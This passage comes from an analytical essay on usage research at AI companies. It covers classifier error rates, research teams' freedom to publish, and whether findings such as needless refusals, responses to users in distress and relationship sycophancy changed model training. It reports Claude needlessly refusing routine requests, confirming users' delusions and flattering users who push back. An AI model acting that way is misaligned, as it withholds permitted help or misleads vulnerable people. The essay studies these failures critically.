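| Tamkin and colleagues | How worrying a chat is, from 1 to 5 | 200 chats | Rank correlation of 0.84 |
| Anthropic, support study | Type of supportive chat; whether Claude pushed back | 100 chats | 84.3% and 89.8% agreement |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severity of potential disempowerment | 50 chats | About 75% exact agreement, 96% within one level |
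| *Conversation-Level Evidence* | "Asking", "Doing" or "Expressing" | About 200 chats | Precision and recall for "Expressing" |
| *AI Persona* | What the user wanted | 1,600 sessions | Precision of 72.3–90.5% and recall of 77.3–91.6%, by category |

A rank correlation shows that Claude and the human raters put conversations in much the same order, but not that they agree on how many are worrying. A model that scored every conversation one point too high would still have a perfect rank correlation with the human raters.

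An agreement rate can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. In the support study, Claude pushed back in fewer than 10 per cent of supportive conversations. If the test chats had the same mix, a classifier that always answered "no" would have agreed with the human raters more than 90 per cent of the time without detecting any pushback. The 89.8 per cent would be more informative if Anthropic had reported separate figures for the chats with and without pushback. The test chats were also unusual because users had chosen to share them, for example by sending feedback or reporting a bug.

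That study's headline figure, 2.9 per cent of conversations being affective, is sensitive to small errors. If Claude wrongly labelled just 1 per cent of the non-affective conversations as affective, about a third of the 2.9 per cent would be mistakes. A test on 100 chats is too small to reveal an error rate that low.

Sharma and colleagues were looking for something much rarer, severe potential for distorted beliefs, and found it in 0.076 per cent of conversations. That figure includes any false alarms, so they can't exceed about 0.076 per cent of all conversations, and the specificity must be above 99.9 per cent. The 50-fold exaggeration in the worked example is therefore impossible here. But false alarms could still account for most of the 0.076 per cent or almost none of it. Testing 50 ordinary chats can't show which, because even with no false alarms, the researchers could only be fairly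 confident that the false-alarm rate was below 6 per cent.

Errors in the other direction are easier to estimate. In their analysis, a smaller model first screened the conversations and kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant ones. The other 10 per cent or so never reached the main classifier, which would make the published rates slightly too low.

The paper's margins of error don't cover these problems, only chance variation in the sample. The researchers estimated the rate of signs of actually distorted beliefs at 0.048 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.052. The interval is narrow because the sample was huge. If the classifier is consistently wrong, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

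When a study publishes its classifier's error rates, as the four-country study did, readers can estimate how far its figures are off. The classifier caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a human labelled "Expressing", but only 35 per cent of those it put in that category belonged there. If these rates held for the whole dataset, the true share would be 0.35 / 0.78, or about 45 per cent, of the measured one, so a measured 10 per cent would mean a true share of about 4.5 per cent. The researchers treated their figure as a noisy upper limit. OpenAI sorts messages into the same three categories, so its "Expressing" figures also call for caution, although its classifier may do better.

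### When people can't agree either

Some questions are hard for human raters as well, and then there is no reliable answer to compare the model with. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the raters did no better than chance, and 1 means that they always agreed.

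Separating work, coursework and personal use is fairly easy. The model in the four-country study had a kappa of 0.82 against a human rater. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a model that classified chats by area of life had a kappa of 0.74 against the labels two reviewers had agreed on.

It is much harder to judge whether the chatbot finished the job. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers read 300 WildChat conversations and marked each as completed, partly completed or not completed. They agreed on 62 per cent, but chance would have produced about 49 per cent, so kappa was only 0.25. The model they were testing matched one of them on 52 per cent of the conversations and the other on 39 per cent. They had deliberately included many unusual cases, and estimated that agreement would be higher across the whole dataset, at 72 and 81 per cent. But they concluded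 that the model was mostly detecting whether a request was concrete enough to complete, which a message like "Hi" is not.

This matters for the Economic Index, because Anthropic cut its productivity forecast roughly in half based on Claude's estimates of its own success. Allowing for failure was surely right, but the size of the cut depends on judgements of success about which two careful readers might often disagree.

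Delegation is also difficult to classify. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people labelled 100 messages as either collaborative or directive, a distinction close to Anthropic's augmentation and automation. They agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.51). The model's agreement with their majority view ranged from 0.20 for image requests to 0.40 for outreach requests. Anthropic classifies whole conversations, which give Claude more context than a single message, so Claude may do better. Still, a change in definition or wording could easily produce the difference between 45 and 49 per cent automation.

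A comparison can be reliable despite many errors if the errors are the same on both sides. *AI Persona* checked whether its errors were. Its classifier was wrong in 16.3 per cent of sessions with a chatty, relational persona and 16.0 per cent with a plainer one, so misclassification was unlikely to have created the reported differences between the two. The developers rarely publish such a check. Sharma and colleagues found far more potential for disempowerment in conversations about relationships than in those about software. Most of that gap is probably real, but a classifier also has more chances to misread a conversation about a marriage than a request to fix a bug.

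### Claude marking Claude

In most of Anthropic's studies, Claude rates conversations in which Claude was the assistant. Anthropic measured success, autonomy and complexity by asking Claude questions about Claude's own transcripts. About 60 per cent of the conversations in the disempowerment study came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated them. If Claude fails to detect sycophancy in an answer it is writing, it may also miss it when rating transcripts.

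The known errors don't all favour Claude. Anthropic's guide suggests that Claude is often too harsh when it describes safety problems. In their test of a preference model, Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude marked answers inconsistently. It sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference between them, or on the same advice because one version included a phrase such as "but you know best".

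The cluster descriptions can help catch mistakes like these, which a percentage alone would not reveal. One classifier in the disempowerment study looked for users who treated Claude as an authority. When the researchers read its clusters, they found that many of the conversations showed the reverse, with users telling Claude to call them "Master".

For coding, Anthropic can compare Claude's judgement with telemetry, the automatic record of what happened on the computer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that telemetry showed code changes in over 90 per cent of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or changing code. The researchers also counted a success as "verified" only if Claude judged that the user had succeeded and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation.

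In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs at least partly succeeded 89 per cent of the time, but met the stricter definition, verified success, only 34 per cent of the time. The other sessions didn't necessarily fail, since many people close the window without running a test or saying thank you. Managers had slightly higher verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because managers are more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

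Telemetry can show that code changed, but not that anyone needed the change. Outside programming, there is usually no such record. METR partly checked estimates of time saved by comparing Claude's guesses at how long tasks would take with the times developers had taken in an earlier study. The two were correlated, but as with the harm ratings, a correlation doesn't rule out bias. Claude's guesses could still be consistently too long or too short.

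### People who aren't in the data

Even with a perfect classifier, the figures would describe only the conversations studied. Most of the published figures come from individual accounts at one company and leave out business customers. Suppose that 40 per cent of chats on individual accounts are personal, but only 5 per cent of those on business accounts. If the two kinds of account produce equal numbers of chats, the true share for the company is 22.5 per cent. A researcher who studied only individual accounts would get about 40 per cent, however many chats they sampled.

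Linked surveys partly solve this problem because they show who the users are. In the survey Anthropic launched in April 2026, managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for other things, such as writing and analysis. Inferring people's jobs from the topics of their chats would therefore miss most of the managers.

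But the survey also has a selection problem that affects its results. Only 12 per cent of the linked respondents were women, and their share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, even after Anthropic allowed for occupation. If women had made up half the respondents and used Claude in the same way, the average share of automated sessions would have been nearly 3 points lower. Reweighting can correct for a known imbalance like this one, but it can't do much about people who use Claude too rarely to be included or who never answered.

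### After the conversation ends

A transcript also stops when the user stops typing. It won't show whether Marta sent her letter, whether Mr Baird gave her six more weeks, or whether she would have got them by phoning him. Anthropic's coding researchers also don't know whether people used the code or threw it away.

Without data on outcomes, some harms are almost invisible. The disempowerment study could count regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so it would miss someone who left a partner on Claude's advice and regretted it a year later.

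Surveys and interviews can capture what happens after a chat ends, such as a quarrel or a promotion that transcripts don't record. In Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 users, many reported large gains in productivity along with worries about losing their jobs. But people are less reliable at judging what caused a change in their lives, or even at estimating how much time a tool has saved them, as METR's study of programmers showed.

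To find out how a chatbot affects people, researchers need to follow people who use it and comparable people who don't. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, analysis of several conversations by the same person, and randomised trials. The last two would require Anthropic to follow individuals over time, which its privacy design makes difficult. Its current studies draw a new random sample each time, partly so that nobody can combine the samples to identify a user. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy rules if it began to support long-term research.

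## Who does the research, and how free are they to publish bad news?

Readers can check a published figure for classifier errors, but they have no way to examine an unpublished study. A few employees at each developer choose what to study about users, and their employer decides whether to publish the results. Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from the researchers themselves, including some who resigned.

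### Nine people among 2,000

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team began when Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and former OpenAI policy director, recruited Deep Ganguli from Stanford to make sure that AI "interacts positively with people". Ganguli worked alone until the research scientist Esin Durmus joined in February 2023, a month before Claude's launch, according to Field. At first they tested models before release and tried to predict what people would do with them. After the launch they had no way to find out how thousands, and later millions, of people were using Claude, so the team built the tool that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights.

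By December 2025 the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000. Executives rarely assigned its projects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once messaged Ganguli to suggest a study of AI's economic effects, not realising that the team was already discussing one. That study became the Economic Index. This suggests that the team had a good deal of freedom and that Amodei wasn't following its work closely.

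Ganguli had the most contact with the company's leaders. He didn't talk to Amodei regularly, but he met the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, every month, and they often discussed how the team could do more to improve Anthropic's products. Most members told Field that they would like Anthropic to use their findings more, both in training its models and in products such as Claude Code. Most also complained that they had too little time and too few people for everything they wanted to study.

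Ganguli says his job is to find and publish "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reason to keep quiet. Two of his recruits, Saffron Huang and Kunal Handa, had been choosing between his team and graduate school, and worried they would be less free at Anthropic than at a university to publish research that made AI companies look bad. He told them that, in his experience, the team could publish such findings. He also told Field that in four years he had never felt unsupported by Anthropic's leaders.

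But the company must approve the team's work. Public relations staff also stayed with Field throughout the visit to Anthropic's offices, so anyone who praised the company's openness that day did so in front of them. They refused a request to see the team's desks, or even a redacted photograph of the desks.

Its publication record is better evidence than these assurances. Miles McCain and Alex Tamkin, working with Anthropic's safeguards staff, reported that people were using Claude to write pornographic stories, and that the company's safety classifiers had missed a network of spam accounts. McCain told Field he was "pretty surprised" that they could be so open about the failures. These failures were fairly easy to admit, though, because rule-breaking users were to blame and the company could present the discovery as good policing. Anthropic also published the disempowerment study of January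 2026, which was a harder test because it reported that Claude itself had confirmed ordinary customers' delusions, and that customers had often given those conversations a thumbs-up.

### Into the Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic formed the Anthropic Institute from the Societal Impacts team, the economists and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what its models can do. Clark runs it as Head of Public Benefit. It began with about 30 people across the three teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, so the figure doesn't show whether Societal Impacts had grown.

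The Institute promised to report candidly what it learned from information that only the builders of frontier systems have. Anthropic put its lobbying interests, such as export controls and infrastructure, in a separate Public Policy team under Sarah Heck. This separation helps because a researcher whose manager also lobbies governments has a reason to prefer convenient numbers, but both groups still answer to the same company.

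The think tank launched after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic following a dispute that lasted weeks and led to a lawsuit. Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that Clark had "no concerns" about research funding. He was in a good position to know, but he also had reason to sound confident.

Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda in May and promised that the Institute would "shape the decisions Anthropic makes". It might persuade the company to release data it would otherwise keep private, or to launch a technology differently. Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helped develop the agenda and whose mission is to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. The Trust can elect members of Anthropic's board, so it could give researchers a way around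 an executive who ignored their findings. The agenda doesn't explain what would happen if the Institute and the executives disagreed.

The public description of the Societal Impacts team has also changed as its members wanted. Anthropic now lists improving its models and products as part of the team's work, including through changes to Claude's behaviour and new evaluations. This could give the team's findings more influence but make the team somewhat less independent. Google DeepMind researchers argued in 2023 that the people who evaluate a system should be separate from those who build it, and a team that helps to change Claude will sometimes have to judge its own changes.

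Neither Field's profile nor the launch announcement gave a budget for any of this, and the figures Anthropic has published cover a wider effort. In June 2026 it pledged $200 million, which ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) linked to calls for the industry to cushion workers against disruption. The money is for addressing that disruption as well as studying it, so a large part may never go to research.

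In October the company announced a much larger source of money, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders agreed, and the board could add 2 per cent each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. But Anthropic would own the fund outright, so a researcher who took its money would still depend on the company.

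### OpenAI's economists

At OpenAI, comparable work has moved between teams. Until October 2024, part of it belonged to AGI Readiness, a group led by Miles Brundage that advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that could match people at most work. Brundage resigned that month, and OpenAI disbanded the group. Fortune (2024) reported that its staff went to other teams. The economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's first chief economist.

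In a farewell post, Brundage said he wanted more freedom to publish. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company, and he had helped write OpenAI's rules. But the limits had become too much for him because OpenAI was now so prominent and people reviewed its publications from so many angles. A paper that must satisfy lawyers, policy staff and the press office can go unpublished just because one of them keeps asking for changes, even if nobody orders the researcher to suppress a finding.

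Tom Cunningham, a main author of *How People Use ChatGPT*, left OpenAI in September 2025, the month the study came out. WIRED reported in December that, in a parting message, he had told colleagues their team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Unnamed sources also told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving the team.

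Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should still talk about hard subjects, but that because it was also putting AI into the world, it had to build solutions as well as publish research on problems. The sociotechnical critics want something similar, since they complain about research that changes nothing. But a finding might have to wait until somebody has a solution to go with it. The problems a company can't solve, such as law firms no longer hiring paralegals, would then be the least likely to reach the public.

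OpenAI told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work, and that the team's rigorous analysis helped policymakers and the public understand AI's effects. This did not address the complaint, which was about which results OpenAI published, not how much research it did.

The team has published a lot since then, including the Signals data. In OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, it describes itself as "a small team within an AI lab" that can't be the only source of truth. It covers some uncomfortable subjects, including layoffs, the way firms reorganise around AI, and the distribution of economic power.

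OpenAI also chooses how to present its results. In April 2026 it published *The AI jobs transition framework*, which put 18 per cent of US jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term. Morningstar reported that OpenAI's economists were pushing back against gloomier forecasts and thought even these jobs were more likely to be reorganised or to multiply than to disappear. A union could have used the same analysis to write a headline about nearly 29 million jobs at higher risk, since the US has about 160 million jobs. The report does warn readers against overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run effects.

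Something similar happened with OpenAI's study of scientists in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) describes an announcement that combined this estimate with plans to give more researchers free access to ChatGPT. In the same research, scientists also complained about having to check the answers, but only the estimate helps to promote free accounts.

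It isn't clear from the outside whom OpenAI's economists report to. OpenAI filed *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) under "Global Affairs" on its website, while an undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Economist*, listed a job on their team under Finance. Website categories are poor evidence of who reports to whom, but neither Global Affairs nor Finance is a research department.

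### Two resignations on one Monday

The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, according to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026). She explained her reasons in The New York Times two days after resigning.

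According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, Hitzig argued that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that using these disclosures to sell advertisements created a serious risk of manipulation. She did not object to advertising as such. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but she expected these promises to weaken over time. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes her warning that the company was building an economic engine with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

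Hitzig's complaint was about OpenAI's business, and she didn't accuse the company of blocking a paper. But advertising also affects usage research, because a company that sells ads generally earns more when people spend longer in the app. If its researchers found that heavy use harms some people, the company would lose money by acting on the finding.

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on the same day. He was a senior safety researcher and the first author of the disempowerment study, which had come out weeks before. His two-page letter raised worries that went well beyond AI, and he wrote that he constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". Tech Brew's account of the letter mentions no suppressed research, and Anthropic had published his most awkward results under his own name. Still, the letter is a useful corrective to Field's profile, in which people seemed content and their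 worst complaint was too little time.

A month later Hitzig joined the Anthropic Institute, where her job is to connect its economic research to the training of models. Anthropic had hired a public critic of its rival's business model, but that doesn't show how it would treat an employee who criticised its own.

In February, OpenAI also dissolved the seven-person mission alignment team it had created in 2024 to keep its work true to its founding mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", and by July he was leaving the company. According to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), he told staff that no single incident had prompted his departure. Neither this team nor most of AGI Readiness studied users. Both teams were short-lived, which suggests that OpenAI finds it easier to keep a team that measures its product than one that questions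 its direction, although two cases are limited evidence.

Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is weak evidence that they had no complaints. Until then, the company asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public after a researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, declined to sign and Vox reported the terms. OpenAI then ended the practice.

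### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

In December 2025 Field wrote that the Societal Impacts team had no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors. Google still produced ATLAS and, with MIT FutureTech, the survey of scientists, and Microsoft published two large studies of Copilot. These studies cover tasks, topics and time, but none of them measures whether users become lonelier or more dependent on the product.

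In a well-known dispute in December 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She said that Google fired her, and Google said that it had accepted her resignation. Google's head of AI research said that the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of the company's standards. Every research organisation should stop bad papers, but a company that wanted to stop an embarrassing one would give the same reason, so company review is hard to judge from outside.

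Meta gave a similar explanation in a case about its social networks. Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe a 2020 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta buried the result. Meta says it stopped the work because the method was flawed. Universities ran the later experiment that found a similar effect on loneliness when people stopped using AI assistants, so no AI company could have cancelled it.

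Field's remark was about dedicated teams, and it is a year old. Meta and xAI may have published usage research on their chatbots since then.

### What employees can see and what they ask

The public record allows a fuller comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | Societal Impacts, inside the Anthropic Institute | Economic Research |
| Size | Nine in December 2025; about 30 in the whole Institute at its launch | "A small team" |
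| Leadership | Jack Clark, co-founder | Ronnie Chatterji, chief economist |
| Money | $200 million for research and remedies on AI and jobs | No figure in the team's description of itself |
| Control of publication | The company approves the work | The company reviewed publications when Brundage left in 2024 |
| Unwelcome findings it published | Claude confirming delusions; failures of its safety classifiers | Signs of emotional reliance among some heavy users; 18% of US jobs at higher risk |
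| Dispute over publication | None that team members reported in December 2025 | Cunningham's departure |

Anthropic looks better by most of these measures, but it has had less time to be tested. Its team spent its first years in a research lab with no product to protect.

The argument for employing these researchers is that nobody else could do the work. Anthropic asks applicants to help it uncover "what only a frontier lab can see", and for rare harms this is nearly true. Sharma and his colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of the conversations they studied. A university team with 5,000 donated chats would expect to find about four such cases, too few to show who was at risk or why. Ganguli says access to usage data is one reason he prefers Anthropic to a university.

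The opposing argument is that a salary affects which questions occur to people, even when they are honest. Someone who thinks Anthropic shouldn't exist is unlikely to apply for a job there. Those who do join may, according to Field, earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and hold millions in stock options, so bad news about the company can cost them money. They also learn the company's habits early. Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and mentioned having shown the post to the company's communications staff first. Carlsmith was speaking in a personal capacity and hadn't yet started the job.

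The Institute's agenda provides evidence for both arguments. Its questions include whether relying on AI erodes critical thinking, whether larger firms will have more reason to spy on their workers, and how anyone could slow an explosion in AI capabilities. Few companies would publicly ask themselves such questions. But the agenda doesn't include how Anthropic's own need for revenue affects Claude, or when the company should withdraw a product.

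At a Harvard forum in September 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said he hoped to use economics to show the company the trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interest in its decisions. He is also exploring whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, and says he doesn't know if that's possible. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports him saying that research should help society make choices that Anthropic "shouldn't be the ones to unilaterally make". For that to happen, the company would have to publish its analysis of its own trade-offs, including those where it put its commercial interest first.

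A law student at the same event asked McCrory about the American missile strike in February on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Members of Congress had asked whether the military used AI to pick the target, including a system that reportedly incorporated Claude. Officials had told Bloomberg that some personnel relied too heavily on the system's AI. McCrory said he wasn't familiar with the details, which is understandable for an economist. But excessive reliance on AI is something usage researchers study, and because their published data come mostly from people chatting on individual accounts, they never had to decide whether to ask about the military.

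Readers can't tell from the unwelcome findings a company publishes how many it holds back. Suppose a team finishes 20 studies, of which 10 flatter the company and 10 are critical. If the company publishes all the flattering studies and half of the critical ones, readers see 15 accurate studies, a third of them critical. They may well think the company is candid, with no way of knowing that half of the original studies were critical.

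Medicine had this problem with drug trials, and journals responded by refusing to publish a trial unless the researchers had registered it before it began. A public register listing each usage study started, and the reason if it stopped, would reveal little to competitors. It would also protect the researchers, because if an executive buried a result, the public could still see that the study had been started.

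## Have the findings changed how models are trained?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have changed their models in response to unwelcome findings about real use, and each has published figures showing that a model behaved better after retraining. Neither has shown how much of the improvement came from its research on users.

Evidence that a finding changed a model can have four levels:

1. The company says that it used the finding.
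2. It describes the change, for example what new training data it made.
3. It measures the model's behaviour before and after.
4. It isolates the cause, ideally by training the same model with and without the change.

A company risks nothing by saying that it used a finding. Describing how it did so gives critics something to examine, and measuring the effect might produce a bad result. But a new model differs from the previous one in many ways, so a better score may have little to do with the finding. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 10 per cent of conversations and its successor does so in 5 per cent. If the successor's rate would have been 5.5 per cent without the training data based on the finding, that data explains only a tenth of the improvement.

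| What the research looked at | Company says it used the finding | Describes the change | Measures a result | Isolates the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics that Claude needlessly refused (Anthropic, 2024) | Yes | In outline | No figure given | No |
| Users in distress or attached to ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flattery in personal advice (Anthropic, 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
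| Values that Claude expresses (Anthropic, 2025) | Only to look for people evading its safeguards | No | No | No |

### Needless refusals

Analysts can use the tool that Tamkin and colleagues presented in 2024 to look for clusters in which Claude refused an unusual share of requests. For example, Claude might refuse 12 per cent of requests in a cluster called "End frozen computer programs", against 1 per cent in the clusters around it. Programmers talk about "killing" a program when they force it to stop, so Claude may have mistaken routine questions for violent ones.

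In an interview released with the tool, Tamkin and colleagues said that when staff decided the refusals in such a cluster made no sense, they hired people to write training examples on that topic and added synthetic data. Staff kept the users' own chats out of the training set, in line with Anthropic's rule at the time against training on them by default.

This account describes a general method, partly in terms of what the team "can do", so it's hard to tell how often Anthropic had used it or how far refusals fell. The method also relies on each cluster's name and description, which Claude tends to make sound worse than the chats are, so a harmless topic with an alarming name could look like one that Claude was right to refuse.

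### OpenAI's update for people in distress

OpenAI gave a much fuller account on 27 October 2025, about three weeks after updating ChatGPT's default model. The update dealt with conversations that showed signs of psychosis or mania, were about self-harm or suicide, or showed emotional reliance.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the process. Staff first wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, covering the signs to look for and what makes a reply good or bad. They drew on real conversations and user research, and asked outside clinicians to check their definitions. Then they retrained the model, changed the product and measured the results. The guide to emotional reliance built on the company's earlier work, which probably includes its study with MIT.

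OpenAI also estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 per cent, some of them the same people, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, that is about 70,000, 150,000 and 150,000 people. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improved.

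More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Some wrote ideal replies for the model to learn from, and others rated the replies of different models. In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The retrained model gently tells the user that no aircraft can do that, suggests calming exercises and asks whether there is someone they could talk to. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude had sometimes responded to similar beliefs with "CONFIRMED".

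OpenAI measured the results in three ways:

| Kind of conversation | Fall in poor replies in real traffic | Fall in poor replies as rated by clinicians | Good replies on hard automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

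The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older one, while the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5.

The automated tests show the largest gains but are the weakest evidence. OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, according to *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the company's report on the model's safety tests. A new model can therefore look much better on such a test without being better overall. Suppose two equally good models each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, with only 10 failures in common. On a test made up of the first model's 100 failures, the first model scores zero and the second scores 90 per cent.

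The figures from real traffic avoid this problem, but OpenAI reported them as reductions without stating the starting rate. The reductions were also not due to retraining alone. OpenAI had begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, and it credited the fall in poor replies about self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the improved model. When two of the clinicians rated the same reply, they agreed on whether it was poor 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

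OpenAI's case still comes closer than any other to isolating a cause. Only seven weeks separated the two versions of GPT-5, and most of the improvement came in the areas the company had targeted. In eleven older categories, such as hate and extremism, scores rose by about five percentage points on average. In the two new categories, emotional reliance and mental health, they rose by 47 and 65 points. The way OpenAI built the new tests probably explains some of that gap, but the older tests were deliberately hard too. The model's accuracy on short factual questions fell slightly, from 46 to 44 per cent, possibly because of the update.

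### Flattery in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (30 April 2026) follows one problem, sycophancy, from real chats to new training data and then to a test of the new models. Sycophancy has been a well-known fault in chatbots since at least April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

The researchers sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. A classifier found that in about 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or move to another country. Health and wellness made up 27 per cent of this group, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and personal finance 11 per cent.

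A second classifier looked for sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of all the conversations, but in 38 per cent of those about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. The researchers chose to work on relationships because that subject had the largest number of sycophantic conversations, roughly 1,100, or a third of all the sycophantic conversations in the sample. Sometimes Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped users to read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

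Suppose Marta Oduya, the invented baker, asks Claude whether her sister is selfish for not helping clean up the flooded cellar. Claude suggests the sister may have her reasons. Marta replies with six more complaints, and Claude now agrees that the sister is selfish, although it has heard only Marta's side.

People pushed back against Claude like this in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. Anthropic thinks pressure makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and has only one side of the story.

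Pushback doesn't explain much of the difference between relationships and other subjects, though. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by 9 points and is 6 points more common in conversations about relationships, the extra pushback would add only about half a point to their rate, which is 16 points above the overall average. Unless pushback affects Claude far more in these conversations, most of the gap must have another cause, perhaps the one-sided stories themselves.

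The researchers nevertheless built the new training data around pushback. They identified ways people got Claude to give in, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them in invented conversations about relationships. Claude gave two answers in each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. In the usual version of this method, training makes the model more likely to give answers like the one with the higher grade. Users' ratings would have been risky to use instead, because people tend to approve of conversations that could distort their judgement.

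Anthropic says this work shaped two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The sample ran into April, and both models were ready for testing before the end of that month, so the researchers probably found the patterns in the first weeks of data or in earlier work.

The researchers tested the new models on real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic. People had shared these conversations through the feedback button. The researchers gave the new model part of each conversation, presented the earlier replies as its own, and let it continue. This makes the test harder because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said.

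In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also did better than the older models. When one person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept switching its answer under pushback. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

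Anthropic acknowledges it can't tell how much the new data contributed to the fall. Many things change between one model and the next, and Anthropic had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the data for comparison. Sycophancy also fell in other kinds of personal advice, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the training's effect carried over from relationships to other subjects. But another change that made Opus 4.7 less sycophantic in general would have produced the same results.

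The test has two more weaknesses. As with OpenAI's hard tests, the researchers chose conversations in which older models had failed, which gives a newer model an advantage. Claude also graded the responses in both training and the test, so it could miss the same subtle flattery in both, although staff checked a small subset of the test grades by hand.

To isolate the cause, Anthropic could train a second version of Opus 4.7 without the relationship data and give both versions the same conversations. It would only have to repeat the later stages of training, but that is still expensive for a model nobody will use. Testing a smaller model would be cheaper, though the result might not hold for a larger one.

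Even that comparison would measure only Claude's replies, not what users did with the advice. About 22 per cent of people mentioned also looking for support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. Anthropic can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom users would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing people after they receive advice.

### Tests made from real chats

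Research on users can also change training indirectly. Developers alternate between training a model and testing it, so a problem is harder to overlook once it is part of the standard tests.

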